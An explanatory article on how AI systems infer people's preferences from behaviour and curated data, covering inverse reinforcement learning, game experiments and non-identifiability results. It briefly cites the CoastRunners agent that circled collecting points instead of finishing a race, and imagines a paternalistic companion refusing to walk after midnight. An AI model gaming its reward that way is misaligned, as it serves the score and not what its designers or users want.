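# How AI systems infer what people want from observed behaviour and from curated data

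## What a system observes and what it is asked to infer

Preference inference is working out what a person wants from data about them, so that a machine can act for them. A recommender system faces this problem when it picks the next video, and a chat assistant faces it when it picks an answer. Computer games are convenient for studying it because a game can record everything the player does, and an experimenter can assign the player a goal and so know in advance what the system should infer.

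Suppose an AI system, the *controller*, chooses the actions of a companion character in an adventure game, and its job is to serve the player's wishes. The player needs to get from a village to a castle, either by a long road along the cliffs or by a short tunnel through the hill. The player has taken the cliff road on every trip so far. As the player sets off again, the companion can either lead the way along the cliffs or point out the tunnel.

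The player may take the cliff road because they love the view, because they never noticed the tunnel, or out of habit, having walked it on the first day and kept to it since. The log looks the same in each case, but the right help differs. Mentioning the tunnel would interrupt a player who loves the view, but would probably please one who never found it. If the player is following a habit, it is hard to say whether they would want to hear about the tunnel, since they may have no opinion until somebody raises it.

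A *situation* is everything in the game at a given moment that could matter, such as where the player stands, how much health is left, and whether wolves are nearby. An *action* is what the player or the companion does next. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. "Turn left at the fork when heading for the castle" is part of one. A *reward function* gives situations and actions numerical scores, which researchers use to represent what someone wants. The person prefers the walk whose scores add up to the higher total. Each stretch of cliff adds to the total for someone who loves scenery, while each minute on the road subtracts from it for someone who only wants to arrive.

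The companion sees samples of the player's policy but never a reward function, and programmers who try to write a reward function by hand tend to get it slightly wrong. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent trained to maximise its score went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Such errors make it appealing to infer the reward function from behaviour instead, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning.

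How accurate the recovered reward function must be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the aim is only to imitate someone, it matters little whether the inferred preferences are the person's real ones, as long as the imitation is good. A companion deciding whether to mention the tunnel does need the real preferences, because its decision depends on why the player walks along the cliffs.

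### Four senses of "what people want"

Even if the companion knew why the player took the cliff road, it would still need to know what counts as serving the player, because "what the player wants" can mean at least four things. It can mean what the player does, which is to take the cliff road, or what the player says, perhaps "get me to the castle quickly". It can also mean what the player would endorse after thinking it over, knowing about the tunnel. Finally, it can mean what is good for the player, which at two in the morning before a working day may be to stop playing and sleep.

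A preference inferred from what someone does is a *revealed preference*. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* lists three advantages of using revealed preferences to guide machines: the data are available to the machine, economists have studied the method thoroughly, and the machine can respond in real time. But people choose badly for many reasons, including ignorance, addiction and heavy discounting of the future. They also adapt to their circumstances, so someone with few opportunities may come to want little, and a record of their choices will then show modest wants. Similarly, game players who have got lost too often sometimes stop looking for new paths.

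Economists have tried to identify when choices are likely to mislead. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, meaning the person's actual interests. They name five factors that make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing and intertemporal choice. All five could affect the player's choice of the cliff road. The game's route marker may follow the cliffs by default, the map may be hard to read, the player may be new, or a popular streamer may have praised the view. The player may also choose a pleasant walk now and miss the battle they had hoped to reach before bed.

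A *stated preference* is one that a person puts into words or gives as a rating. Taking words literally is dangerous. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and a companion told to hurry might lead a badly wounded player through a tunnel full of monsters. Understanding the intention behind an instruction takes a lot of background knowledge, and the intention may itself rest on a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences sets out two competing views of what kind of evidence an answer is. It could be simply more behaviour, like walking or buying, or it could be a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind. A companion that treats the player's sentence as one more action weighs it against the whole log, while one that treats it as a report can reasonably let that sentence overrule the log.

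People can state preferences about things they can never choose between, such as which lottery prize to win, and a player can say they want a boat in a game that has none. But what people say often differs from what they do. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites work on this "attitude-behavior gap" that goes back to 1934.

The preferences a person would endorse on reflection are a more attractive target, but they are much harder to observe. The Encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson, who defines a person's ideally considered preferences as those they would have after thorough deliberation, in a calm mood, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. It adds that there seems to be no easy way to work out what a given person's would be. Logs don't contain these preferences, so someone has to estimate them by correcting the preferences people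 actually show, and the correction comes from outside the data. The companion can get part of the way by mentioning the tunnel and seeing what the player does next, since this gives the player the information, though not the deliberation.

Philosophers disagree about what is good for a person. Some point to material conditions such as food and health, others to the satisfaction of wishes, and others to a state of mind such as happiness. On the first and third views, someone other than the player can judge what is good for the player, which invites paternalism. For example, a companion might refuse to walk anywhere after midnight, which few players would welcome.

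In the essay "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen criticized economists for giving each person a single preference ordering that was supposed to reflect their interests, represent their welfare, sum up their idea of what should be done and describe what they actually chose. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked, in the central passage, which the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. The same question applies to a reward function, which is a single ordering with numbers attached. Its designers have to decide which of these four things it represents, because the mathematics doesn't determine this.

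### Behavioural data and curated data

The data for such a function come in two broad kinds. *Behavioural data* are records of what people did for their own purposes, such as gameplay logs, clicks and reactions. *Curated data* are examples, comparisons or instructions that someone selected or produced in order to train a system. A skilled player who records an example walk to the castle to teach the companion has made a curated *demonstration*, a recorded sequence of situations and actions that a system learns from.

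| | Behavioural data | Curated data |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced them, and why | People pursuing their own ends, with no thought of training anything | People whom a developer asked or paid to show or judge good behaviour, and developers picking from existing records |
| What has gone | Little by design, though people who quit or never joined leave no trace | Whatever the developer thought bad, irrelevant or unclear |
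| What is cheap | Volume, since every session adds more | A direct verdict on the cases the developer has in mind |
| What is missing | Reasons, and any sign of which options the person knew about | Everyday mess, cases nobody thought of, and the views of people nobody asked |

Developers often use curated judgements, such as annotators' comparisons of two outputs, to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would judge an output or a stretch of behaviour. The model can score any behaviour, including behaviour unlike anything the annotators saw, and the score alone does not show that it is an estimate.

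Behavioural and curated data differ by degree. Suppose a studio keeps only the gameplay logs of sessions in which the player reached the castle within a time limit, because it thinks these show competent play. Each remaining session is behavioural, since the players were playing for themselves, but the collection is curated. The time limit has removed most of the players who take the slower route for the view. A companion that learned from this collection would infer that players prefer the tunnel, which is true of the players in the collection only because of how the studio selected them.

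When an annotator compares two outputs for a curated dataset, the comparison is also behaviour, possibly hurried, and researchers commonly treat it like any other choice. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that researchers use the same model of slightly error-prone choice for goal-directed actions and for direct comparisons between options.

Leaving the data unfiltered also involves the developer's judgement. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* asks whose behaviour a system should learn from, and whether the data should include everyone or leave out people who are plainly unethical. Including everyone is one answer to that question. The paper's larger point is that a record of what people do cannot by itself establish what a machine ought to do. The people in it could be mistaken, and recording more behaviour does not rule that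 out.

### From revealed preference to the two gaps

Economists were inferring preferences from records of behaviour before computing reached its present scale. Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938, hoping to free consumer theory from "any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in the economist Alan Isaac's lecture notes). As Demuynck and Hjertstrand explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (2019), a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was also affordable has revealed a preference for the first. These choices must be consistent to yield a ranking. Samuelson's weak axiom says that someone who has revealed a preference for one bundle over another should not reveal the reverse on a different occasion. Samuelson later added the proviso that behaviour reveals a pattern of preference "if there is such a consistent pattern".

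People's choices are often inconsistent, or it is hard to tell whether they are consistent. Li cites a pair of experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference rule out. Some choices that look inconsistent are sensible. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a dinner guest, Erna, declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. Her choices break the weak axiom, but they make sense because she thinks it is impolite to take the last piece of fruit. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Similarly, a player who takes the tunnel when wolves are close and the cliffs otherwise has reversed a preference only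 if "tunnel with wolves behind" counts as the same option as "tunnel", and someone has to decide whether it does.

An economist can work out from prices what else the shopper could have bought, and the theory assumes that the shopper knowingly passed it over. But in the player's case, the game's map shows only that the tunnel was open, not whether the player knew. Skalse and Abate report a study by Freedman and colleagues (2020), which found that when a system is wrong about which options a person was choosing among, the effect on the inferred preferences is in some cases catastrophic.

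Machine learning adopted the assumption anyway. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, inverse reinforcement learning and the training of language models on human judgements both explicitly treat behaviour as roughly maximising a sum of rewards. Much work on recommenders assumes that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one they find most rewarding. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or showing anything about their values. The companion at the fork faces the same gap between behaviour and preference.

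The situations in the data can also differ from those in which the system is used, a difference usually called *distribution shift*. Samuelson's early results assumed an observer who could see what a consumer would buy at every set of prices. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat studied the more realistic case of a finite list of purchases. He proved that such a list passes a certain consistency test exactly when at least one numerical ranking of the options would explain all of it. The theorem does not cover purchases that are not on the list. Choices provide information only about the situations in which people made them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* gives the example of emergencies, which are rare in any record but are sometimes the cases that matter most.

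Suppose the companion has got the first gap right, and the player does love the view. One evening the player has to carry a dying ally to the castle's healer. Every walk in the log was peaceful, so the player never had to choose between the scenery and a life. A companion that copies the player's past actions will set off along the cliffs, and so will one that has inferred a reward for scenery. Skalse and Abate note that inferring a goal can make a system more robust than plain copying outside its training data, but here the log contains no evidence about the part of the goal that matters.

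## Inferring a player's preferences from recorded play

A programmer can build a companion from a log of the player's walks by *behaviour cloning*, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the player's recorded action from the situation at the time. Nothing in the trained policy represents a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the log, and the companion then looks for actions that score well on it.

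Cloning works as long as the companion meets situations like those in the log, but its own small errors lead it into situations the log doesn't cover. Suppose a cloned companion walks the cliff road for 100 steps, with a 1% chance of a wrong step each time. If it got straight back onto the road after every error, it would spend about one of the 100 steps off the road. But the log comes from a player who stayed on the road, so it has no examples of getting back. A companion that never recovers spends an average of 37 steps off the road in a 100-step walk and 114 in a 200-step walk, about three times as many for twice the distance.

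A companion that has inferred the player's goal can find its way back from the wrong side of the hill, because it still has a reason to reach the castle. It can also pursue that goal in a level the player has never visited, or find a better view than any the player found.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) compared IRL with copying on a 128 by 128 grid where a few regions carried rewards. The copier repeated the expert's action in any cell the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more recorded walks than IRL to get near the expert's score, because each copied action applied to only one cell, while knowing which regions were valuable could guide movement across the whole grid. A neural network trained to copy would at least generalise between similar cells, but *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker,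 Gleave and Russell, 2018) cites two studies in which this approach, known as behavioural cloning, did badly on most Atari games. One of those studies used human play. The paper also cites an IRL method, published by Uchibe in 2018, that rarely beat cloning on video games, so inferring a goal helps only if the inference is good.

### From actions to a reward function

Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, trace the first algorithms for the problem to Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell start by assuming that the recorded behaviour is optimal. A candidate reward function then has to pass a test in every situation: the player's action must be worth at least as much as any alternative, counting everything that follows from it, with later rewards discounted. A reward function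 that gives zero to everything passes, because every action is then equally good, and many others pass too. Ng and Russell therefore add a rule for choosing among them, which is to maximise

(sum over situations of: value of the recorded action − value of the best alternative) − λ × (sum of the sizes of all rewards)

The first part favours reward functions under which any departure from the player's behaviour would be a clear mistake. The second part, which the programmer weights by the number λ, favours simple reward functions that assign zero reward to most situations. Both are reasonable heuristics, but neither is evidence about the player.

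Abbeel and Ng made the problem smaller by describing each situation with a few *features*, such as "on the cliffs" or "in a fight", and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Only the weights are then unknown. For any policy, one can add up how much of each feature it produces over a trip, again with a discount for later steps. The policy's worth is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its weight. If the companion's totals equal the player's, its walks must be worth the same to the player whatever the weights are. The companion can therefore do as well as the player by the player's own standard, even if nobody learns the weights, provided that the features include everything the player cares about.

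The algorithm for matching the totals runs as follows.

1. Start with any policy and work out its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the player beats every policy tried so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if even that margin is tiny.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

At the end, the programmer either examines the policies on the list and picks one, or has the companion choose one at random at the start of each trip, using probabilities that bring the average totals closest to the player's.

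To test this, one of the two authors drove a simulated car on a motorway for two minutes in each of five styles. In the style "right lane nasty", the driver stayed off the road on the right and came back onto it to hit cars. In "middle lane", the driver stayed in the middle and ran into other cars because he ignored them. Both demonstrations had a collision total of 0.06, so a count of crashes could not have distinguished them. But the algorithm gave collisions a weight of 0.108 for "right lane nasty", the largest of the six weights Abbeel and Ng print for that style, and 0.009 for "middle lane", the smallest. IRL therefore distinguished a driver who wanted to crash from one who didn't care.

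The result is encouraging, but it isn't mathematically guaranteed. Abbeel and Ng say their guarantee covers the totals and not the weights, which only tend to make intuitive sense. Tucker and colleagues add that the resulting policy can't outdo the expert, and that it may do arbitrarily badly if the reward stays the same but the environment works differently. This removes much of the reason to infer the expert's goal instead of copying the expert's behaviour.

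Many behaviours can match the totals, so the method also needs a way to choose among them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the one that spreads probability over paths as evenly as the totals allow, which avoids assuming any preference beyond those needed to match the data. The probability of a path is then proportional to exp(total reward of the path), so paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The algorithm fits the weights by repeated correction. If the recorded paths contain more motorway than the model's paths do, it raises the weight on motorways, and it stops when the totals match.

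Ziebart and colleagues applied this to a real version of the player's choice of road. They had location records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and a map with over 300,000 road segments. The features described the type of road, its speed, its lanes and the turns. The model was tested on trips it had not trained on, given only the start and end of each. Its most likely route overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a simple model in which drivers take the fastest route. The learned preferences improved the prediction by 6.4 percentage points, but the fastest-route assumption alone gave most of the accuracy. Scenery was not among the features, so the model could only have represented a driver's liking for the river as a liking for the kind of road that runs beside it.

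### How much one choice tells

These methods end with a single reward function or a single policy, whereas a companion that has seen three walks ought to be unsure. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir combine prior knowledge with the evidence in a person's actions to get a probability for every candidate reward function. This takes a *behaviour model*, an assumption about how likely each action would be if a given reward function were the true one. The usual choice is *Boltzmann rationality*:

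P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The value of an action includes everything expected to follow from it, and the sign ∝ means that we divide the expression by its sum over all available actions so that the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, so choices give no information about what the person wants. As β grows, the person becomes nearly certain to choose the best action. Ruiz-Serra and Harré describe β as the level of rationality that the observer attributes to the person, and the programmer usually sets it before looking at the data.

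Take the player at the fork, and suppose the companion considers two hypotheses, "wants speed" and "wants scenery", each at 50% to begin with. The preferred route is worth 1 and the other route 0, and β is 2. A player who wants scenery then takes the cliffs with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88, and a player who wants speed takes them by mistake with probability 0.12. After one walk along the cliffs, the probability of "wants scenery" is

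(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

A second walk along the cliffs raises the companion's probability to 0.98. Each cliff walk multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, and each trip through the tunnel divides them by the same amount. Two cliff walks and one tunnel trip therefore bring the probability back to 0.88.

How fast the companion becomes confident depends heavily on β:

| β | "Wants scenery" after one cliff walk | After two |
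|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The log is the same in every row. β also has no meaning apart from the units of reward, since doubling all the values and halving β gives the same probabilities.

The formula also treats each walk as a new decision. If the player chose the cliffs on the first day and has gone there out of habit since, ten walks are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, but the calculation still multiplies the odds by 7.4 each time. It also divides probability only among the hypotheses on its list, so the companion would reach 0.98 just as quickly if the player had never noticed the tunnel.

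A less obvious choice is whether to apply the formula to single actions or to whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. Suppose the cliff road later divides into an upper and a lower path, and a player has no preference among the three routes. Applying the formula to the turn at the fork predicts that the player takes the tunnel half the time. Applying it to whole routes predicts that the player takes each route a third of the time, and so takes the cliff road two times in three. Seeing someone on the cliffs is therefore weaker evidence of a love of scenery when the formula applies to whole routes.

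### Experiments with recorded players

Researchers tried these methods on games in a series of studies between 2011 and 2021. Learning techniques have since advanced, but the studies remain useful because they used few enough data and features that readers can see why each one succeeded or failed.

Tastan and Sukthankar (2011), in *Learning Policies for First Person Shooter Games Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to build computer opponents, or bots, that would fight like people in the shooting game Unreal Tournament. They suspected that bots feel artificial because they value situations differently than people do. A human player, for example, will chase an enemy while nearly dead, for the thrill of it. Tastan and Sukthankar recorded 45 minutes of an expert fighting and classified each moment as one of twelve situations (four levels of health, three distances to the enemy) and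 one of four actions (shoot, move, both or neither). They used Ng and Russell's method to infer a reward for each situation, then computed the bot's policy from those rewards. They applied the same method to short recordings of the expert exploring a map, setting the reward to zero wherever the expert had not been.

The exploring bot collected more health packs in five minutes than two standard bots did. Thirteen young men then played against the learned fighting bot and a standard bot, after they were told that one of the two opponents was a person. Eleven judged the fighting bot human-like overall, and five judged the standard bot human-like. When the participants watched recordings instead, the counts were nine and seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

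It is unclear how much of this success came from the inferred rewards. The bot's aim came from a separate model that copied the expert's errors, with a spread of about 9 degrees at close range and 4 degrees at long range. Overly accurate shooting was a well-known sign of a bot at the time, so realistic misses alone may have convinced some players. The comparison bot had learned nothing from people, and testing against a cloned bot would have been more informative.

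*Learning a Super Mario Controller from Examples of Human Play* (Zambetta, Luo and colleagues, 2014) applied Abbeel and Ng's feature matching to the play of one expert, the most skilful of three volunteers. The controller took as input a five-by-five grid of blocks around Mario and used twenty features, such as jumping, stomping on enemies and collecting coins. After ten rounds, its feature totals nearly equalled the expert's. For moving right, for instance, the expert's total was 6.42 and the controller's was 6.07.

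Zambetta and colleagues conclude from the totals that the expert strongly prefers moving right, which is necessary to finish a level. But the learned weight on moving right is slightly negative, at −0.08, and the weight on jumping is −0.61, although the controller jumps as much as the expert does. Anyone who read these weights as a description of the expert would conclude that he dislikes jumping. The method reproduced the expert's behaviour well but described his motives poorly, which the theory allows for.

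Seventy people with gaming experience then judged video clips. About 26% agreed that the controller's play looked human, roughly the score of the best entry in a 2012 contest for human-like Mario players. Only about 66% said the same of the human expert, so the judgements were an unreliable measure of whether play was human. The controller collected fewer coins than the expert and never took a flower, a power-up in the game. Zambetta and colleagues suggest that coins and flowers often lay outside the five-by-five grid, and that some events were too rare in the expert's play. Someone who saw only the controller's play might wrongly conclude that the expert didn't value flowers.

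Players of story games discover their goals as they play, so inferring their preferences also means accounting for what they know. In *Exploring Apprenticeship Learning for Player Modelling in Interactive Narratives*, Rivera-Villicana, Zambetta and colleagues (2019) used 36 recorded games from 23 people. The games were played on an extract from the text adventure Anchorhead, in which the player investigates a dead family's house and can reach either of two endings. One setting in their algorithm was the number of steps ahead that players are assumed to plan. A short horizon gives something close to copying, while a longer one puts more weight on goals. They tested horizons of one to four steps and set the parameter β to 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

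When Rivera-Villicana and colleagues trained on all the recordings at once, the algorithm never learned to finish the game, so they split the recordings by ending and by type of player. They scored each learned policy against a recorded game by dividing the number of plot points both reached by the number either reached. The average was 0.60 for players who reached the easier ending and 0.23 for those who reached the other. The scores for "explorers" and inexperienced players are identical, as are those for experienced players and players who give up easily. Presumably the same few recordings fell into both groups in each pair, in which case the results can't separate exploring from inexperience. The researchers compared each policy only with games from the group it had learned from, and left testing on unseen players for later work.

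Their best results came with β = 0.1, which they take as evidence that people play such stories imperfectly. That seems right, but a β this low treats the imperfection as near-random noise. Someone who walks past a locked door because they haven't found the key is acting sensibly on what they know, but the algorithm had no better way to account for their ignorance than through a low β.

A human player's real aims are hard to establish, so Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, used computer-controlled soldiers whose orders they knew. In each of 36 simulated battles, one side was ordered to assault, outflank the enemy or fall back. The researchers trained one classifier to guess the order from a summary of that side's movements, and another to guess it from the reward function that IRL had recovered from the same movements. The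 first was right 61% of the time and the second 72%, a difference of four battles. The rewards were inferred from the movements and can't add information, so the gain presumably comes from expressing the same information in a more usable form. Several mistakes came from battles in which the two sides started close together and many soldiers died before any plan took shape, leaving little evidence of the order for any method to find.

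All of these experiments relied on a few hand-picked features. Tucker and colleagues tried to infer rewards from the Atari screen itself, which supplies 28,224 numbers at a time, compared with 376 for a demanding simulated robot. They trained two networks against each other. A policy network plays the game, while a reward network learns to tell that play from the demonstrations and gives higher scores to play that looks more like them. As the policy improves, the reward network has to find subtler differences. The demonstrations were eight games played by an agent already trained on the true score, so they contained no human error.

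On Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks with a paddle, the method performed nearly as well as the expert. On the racing game Enduro, the expert scored over 400 points, and the learned policies scored some points but far fewer. They had learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but they kept hitting other cars. An unmodified version of the method scored nothing.

Some of the difficulties came from the games, where rewards are often abrupt. A shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing. Good play can also take opposite forms. If some demonstrations show players dodging an obstacle to the left and others to the right, a crude learner rewards both and may steer straight into it. Another difficulty resembles Mario's missing flowers, because a reward function can't value an object that isn't in its input. Tucker and colleagues compressed the screen into a short code before passing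 it to the reward network, and standard compression methods tended to lose small objects such as the ball, so they had to design their own. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) used the same kind of image-processing network for Minigrid and DeepCrawl. A program generates the levels in these games, so the learned reward has to apply to levels that no demonstration contains.

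Tucker and colleagues observed in 2018 that programs were much better at pursuing a known objective than at learning one. Agents trained on the true game score beat humans on 70% of Atari games, while no inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method had reached human level on any.

### Prediction and preference

Many uses of a recovered play style need only a good prediction. Rivera-Villicana and colleagues suggest, among other uses, that a studio run simulated players through an unfinished story to find places where people get stuck or reach an ending without the scenes that explain it. Designers can also make opponents that feel human. Rucker and colleagues suggest identifying an overly aggressive opponent in order to lay a trap, which doesn't require knowing whether the opponent enjoys attacking or has never learned to retreat. Ziebart and colleagues propose guessing a driver's destination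 from the first part of a trip and warning of traffic ahead, where a wrong guess would do little harm.

The companion at the fork also needs to know why the player chose a route, and a correct prediction of tomorrow's walk doesn't show that. Testing the model on a held-back part of the log, as Ziebart and colleagues did with taxi trips, doesn't show it either. A player who hadn't noticed the tunnel was also unaware of it on the held-back days, so a model that mistook this for dislike of the tunnel could still pass the test.

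Ruiz-Serra and Harré distinguish desires from beliefs. In IRL, the reward function represents what a person desires, while beliefs enter through the assumed consequences of each action. Researchers commonly work out those consequences from the true rules and map, which assumes that the person knows them. If the player has never heard of the tunnel, the algorithm can account for the extra walking only by adjusting the reward, so it will infer that the player likes cliffs or dislikes tunnels. The inferred reward will predict the player's walks very well until someone points out the tunnel.

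Regular mistakes cause the same problem. Zambetta and colleagues imagine a player who runs into a wall ten times before jumping over it. Their controller might well learn that the player prefers running into the wall. This would predict the player's next attempt quite well, but a game that used it to please the player would mistakenly add more walls.

A good model of a player's style doesn't determine what a studio will use it for. Zambetta and colleagues say one benefit of imitating players is that a game can adapt to each person's style and skill, which keeps them engaged for longer. A studio can check this by counting hours of play, but the count would include hours that players regretted.

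## Why the same behaviour fits many different preferences

After two walks along the cliffs, the companion gave "wants scenery" a probability of 0.98. But both of its hypotheses assumed the player knew about the tunnel. Suppose the programmer adds a third hypothesis, that the player wants speed but has never noticed the tunnel and so always takes the cliff road. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one third, and β, which sets how reliably a player picks the better route, stays at 2.

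| Hypothesis | Chance of one cliff walk | Chance of two | Probability after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants scenery | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Wants speed, knows the tunnel | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Wants speed, doesn't know the tunnel | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |

The last column is the chance of two cliff walks divided by the total of those chances, 1.79. The probability of "wants speed" is now 0.57 and that of "wants scenery" is 0.43, although the log hasn't changed. Part of the drop in "wants scenery" from 0.98 comes from the starting probabilities, since two of the three hypotheses are about speed. If the programmer instead gives scenery a starting probability of a half and each kind of speed-seeker a quarter, "wants scenery" ends up at 0.60, still well below 0.98.

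After ten cliff walks, the probability of the scenery hypothesis falls to 22%, because a scenery lover who errs 12% of the time would probably have wandered into the tunnel by then, while a player who doesn't know the tunnel can't. If players never made mistakes, the scenery lover and the uninformed player would both take the cliffs every time. The first walk would rule out the speed-seeker who knows the tunnel, but the other two hypotheses would stay at 50% each however many walks followed, because the programmer gave them equal odds at the start.

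Showing the player the tunnel does help distinguish "wants speed" from "wants scenery". Suppose the companion points it out after the second walk. If the player then takes the tunnel, the probability of "wants speed" rises to 0.91, and if the player stays on the cliffs, the probability of "wants scenery" rises to 0.85. If the player never made mistakes, one choice would be enough to tell which they want. This assumes that the player understands the hint and then picks the route they prefer, rather than following the companion out of politeness or keeping to the cliffs out of habit.

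### Which ambiguities matter

A reward function is *identifiable* from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Reward functions are almost never identifiable, but often this doesn't matter. Doubling every reward, or adding the same number to the total for every route, doesn't change any decision, so a companion doesn't need to tell such reward functions apart to make the right one.

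Other ambiguities disappear if we observe the person in more environments. If the cliff road passes both a fine view and a shop that sells arrows, we can't tell from the log which one attracts the player, but we could from a level with a view and no shop. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites work by Amin and Singh (2016) showing that a wide enough range of environments removes this kind of ambiguity if the person always acts optimally. Games suit this approach because a designer can build whatever level is needed to distinguish between two explanations.

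Armstrong and Mindermann describe another ambiguity, which arises when the observer doesn't know how the person falls short of rationality. The player who hasn't noticed the tunnel is a mild case, because a hint can point it out. They argue that, in general, this ambiguity may remain however many new levels the designer builds.

### Planners and rewards

They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes everything that affects how people act on what they want, including skill, false beliefs, forgetfulness and bias. They also give the observer a large advantage by assuming that it already knows the person's whole policy. In the game, the companion would know what the player does in every possible situation, including after hearing about the tunnel. The observer then has nothing to learn from watching further and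 only has to split the known policy into a planner and a reward function.

The first theorem shows that any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the player's actual policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces this policy regardless of the reward function it is given. For example, wanting to be eaten by wolves is consistent with walking safely to the castle every evening if the player is bad enough at finding wolves.

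Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) about *regret*, the difference between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. Whatever policy the companion adopts, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. The companion can't rule out that reward function, because the log is consistent with all of them.

The obvious reply is that these explanations are silly, and that a sensible learner prefers simple ones. Similar theorems exist elsewhere in machine learning, and a preference for simplicity usually gets round them. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and find that three absurd explanations do very well:

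- The *indifferent planner* with zero reward. The player wants nothing and would walk the same way whatever they wanted.
- The *greedy planner* with a reward of 1 for whatever the player does in each situation and 0 for anything else. This planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so the player wants exactly what they do, including every collision with a wall.
- The *anti-greedy planner* with the same rewards negated. This planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so the player hates everything they do and does it anyway.

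At the fork, the greedy planner chooses the path with the higher value, and the anti-greedy planner chooses the path with the lower value. The tunnel has a value of 0 for both, but the cliffs have a value of 1 for the greedy planner and −1 for the anti-greedy planner, so both walk along the cliffs.

The absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. Each explanation consists of a planner and a reward function, and running the planner on the reward function gives the policy. That step adds very little to the program, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. A programmer can build each absurd explanation from the policy with a few extra lines, so none of them can be much longer than that program.

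A related argument is more troubling because it doesn't depend on absurd planners. Whatever the correct explanation is, reversing both the preference and the planning gives another explanation that fits the same behaviour. A player who loves the view and plans fairly well becomes a player who hates the view and plans so perversely that they keep ending up in front of it. The two descriptions differ by a couple of minus signs, so they are about equally simple, and we can't use simplicity to distinguish a preference from its opposite.

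Not all of this has the same standing:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Some planner reconciles any reward function with any policy | Proved |
| The three absurd pairs reproduce the person's policy | Proved |
| The absurd pairs are among the simplest explanations | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| Reversing planner and reward gives an equally simple explanation, or nearly so | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
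| The explanation that people would accept is much more complex than the simplest | Conjecture, with informal arguments |

A language is "reasonable" here if short programs in it can express a few basic operations, such as negating a reward function or picking the largest of several numbers. Some such condition is necessary, because someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct explanation and every other explanation takes pages. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary programming languages meet this condition, so it is fairly weak.

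The conjecture is based on what psychologists have found about human error. Describing a real person's planner requires quantifying their biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include that difference. Views about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and sometimes one person's view changes from day to day, so an acceptable explanation contains information that isn't in the behaviour. These are good reasons to expect complexity, but they don't prove it. The problem of reversed preferences remains even if the conjecture is false.

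Some people have suggested changing the measure of simplicity. One could count a program's running time as well as its length, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the absurd explanations still score well. One could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which rules out the three pairs above. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a programmer could use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in others, and so divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

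### What the observer has to add

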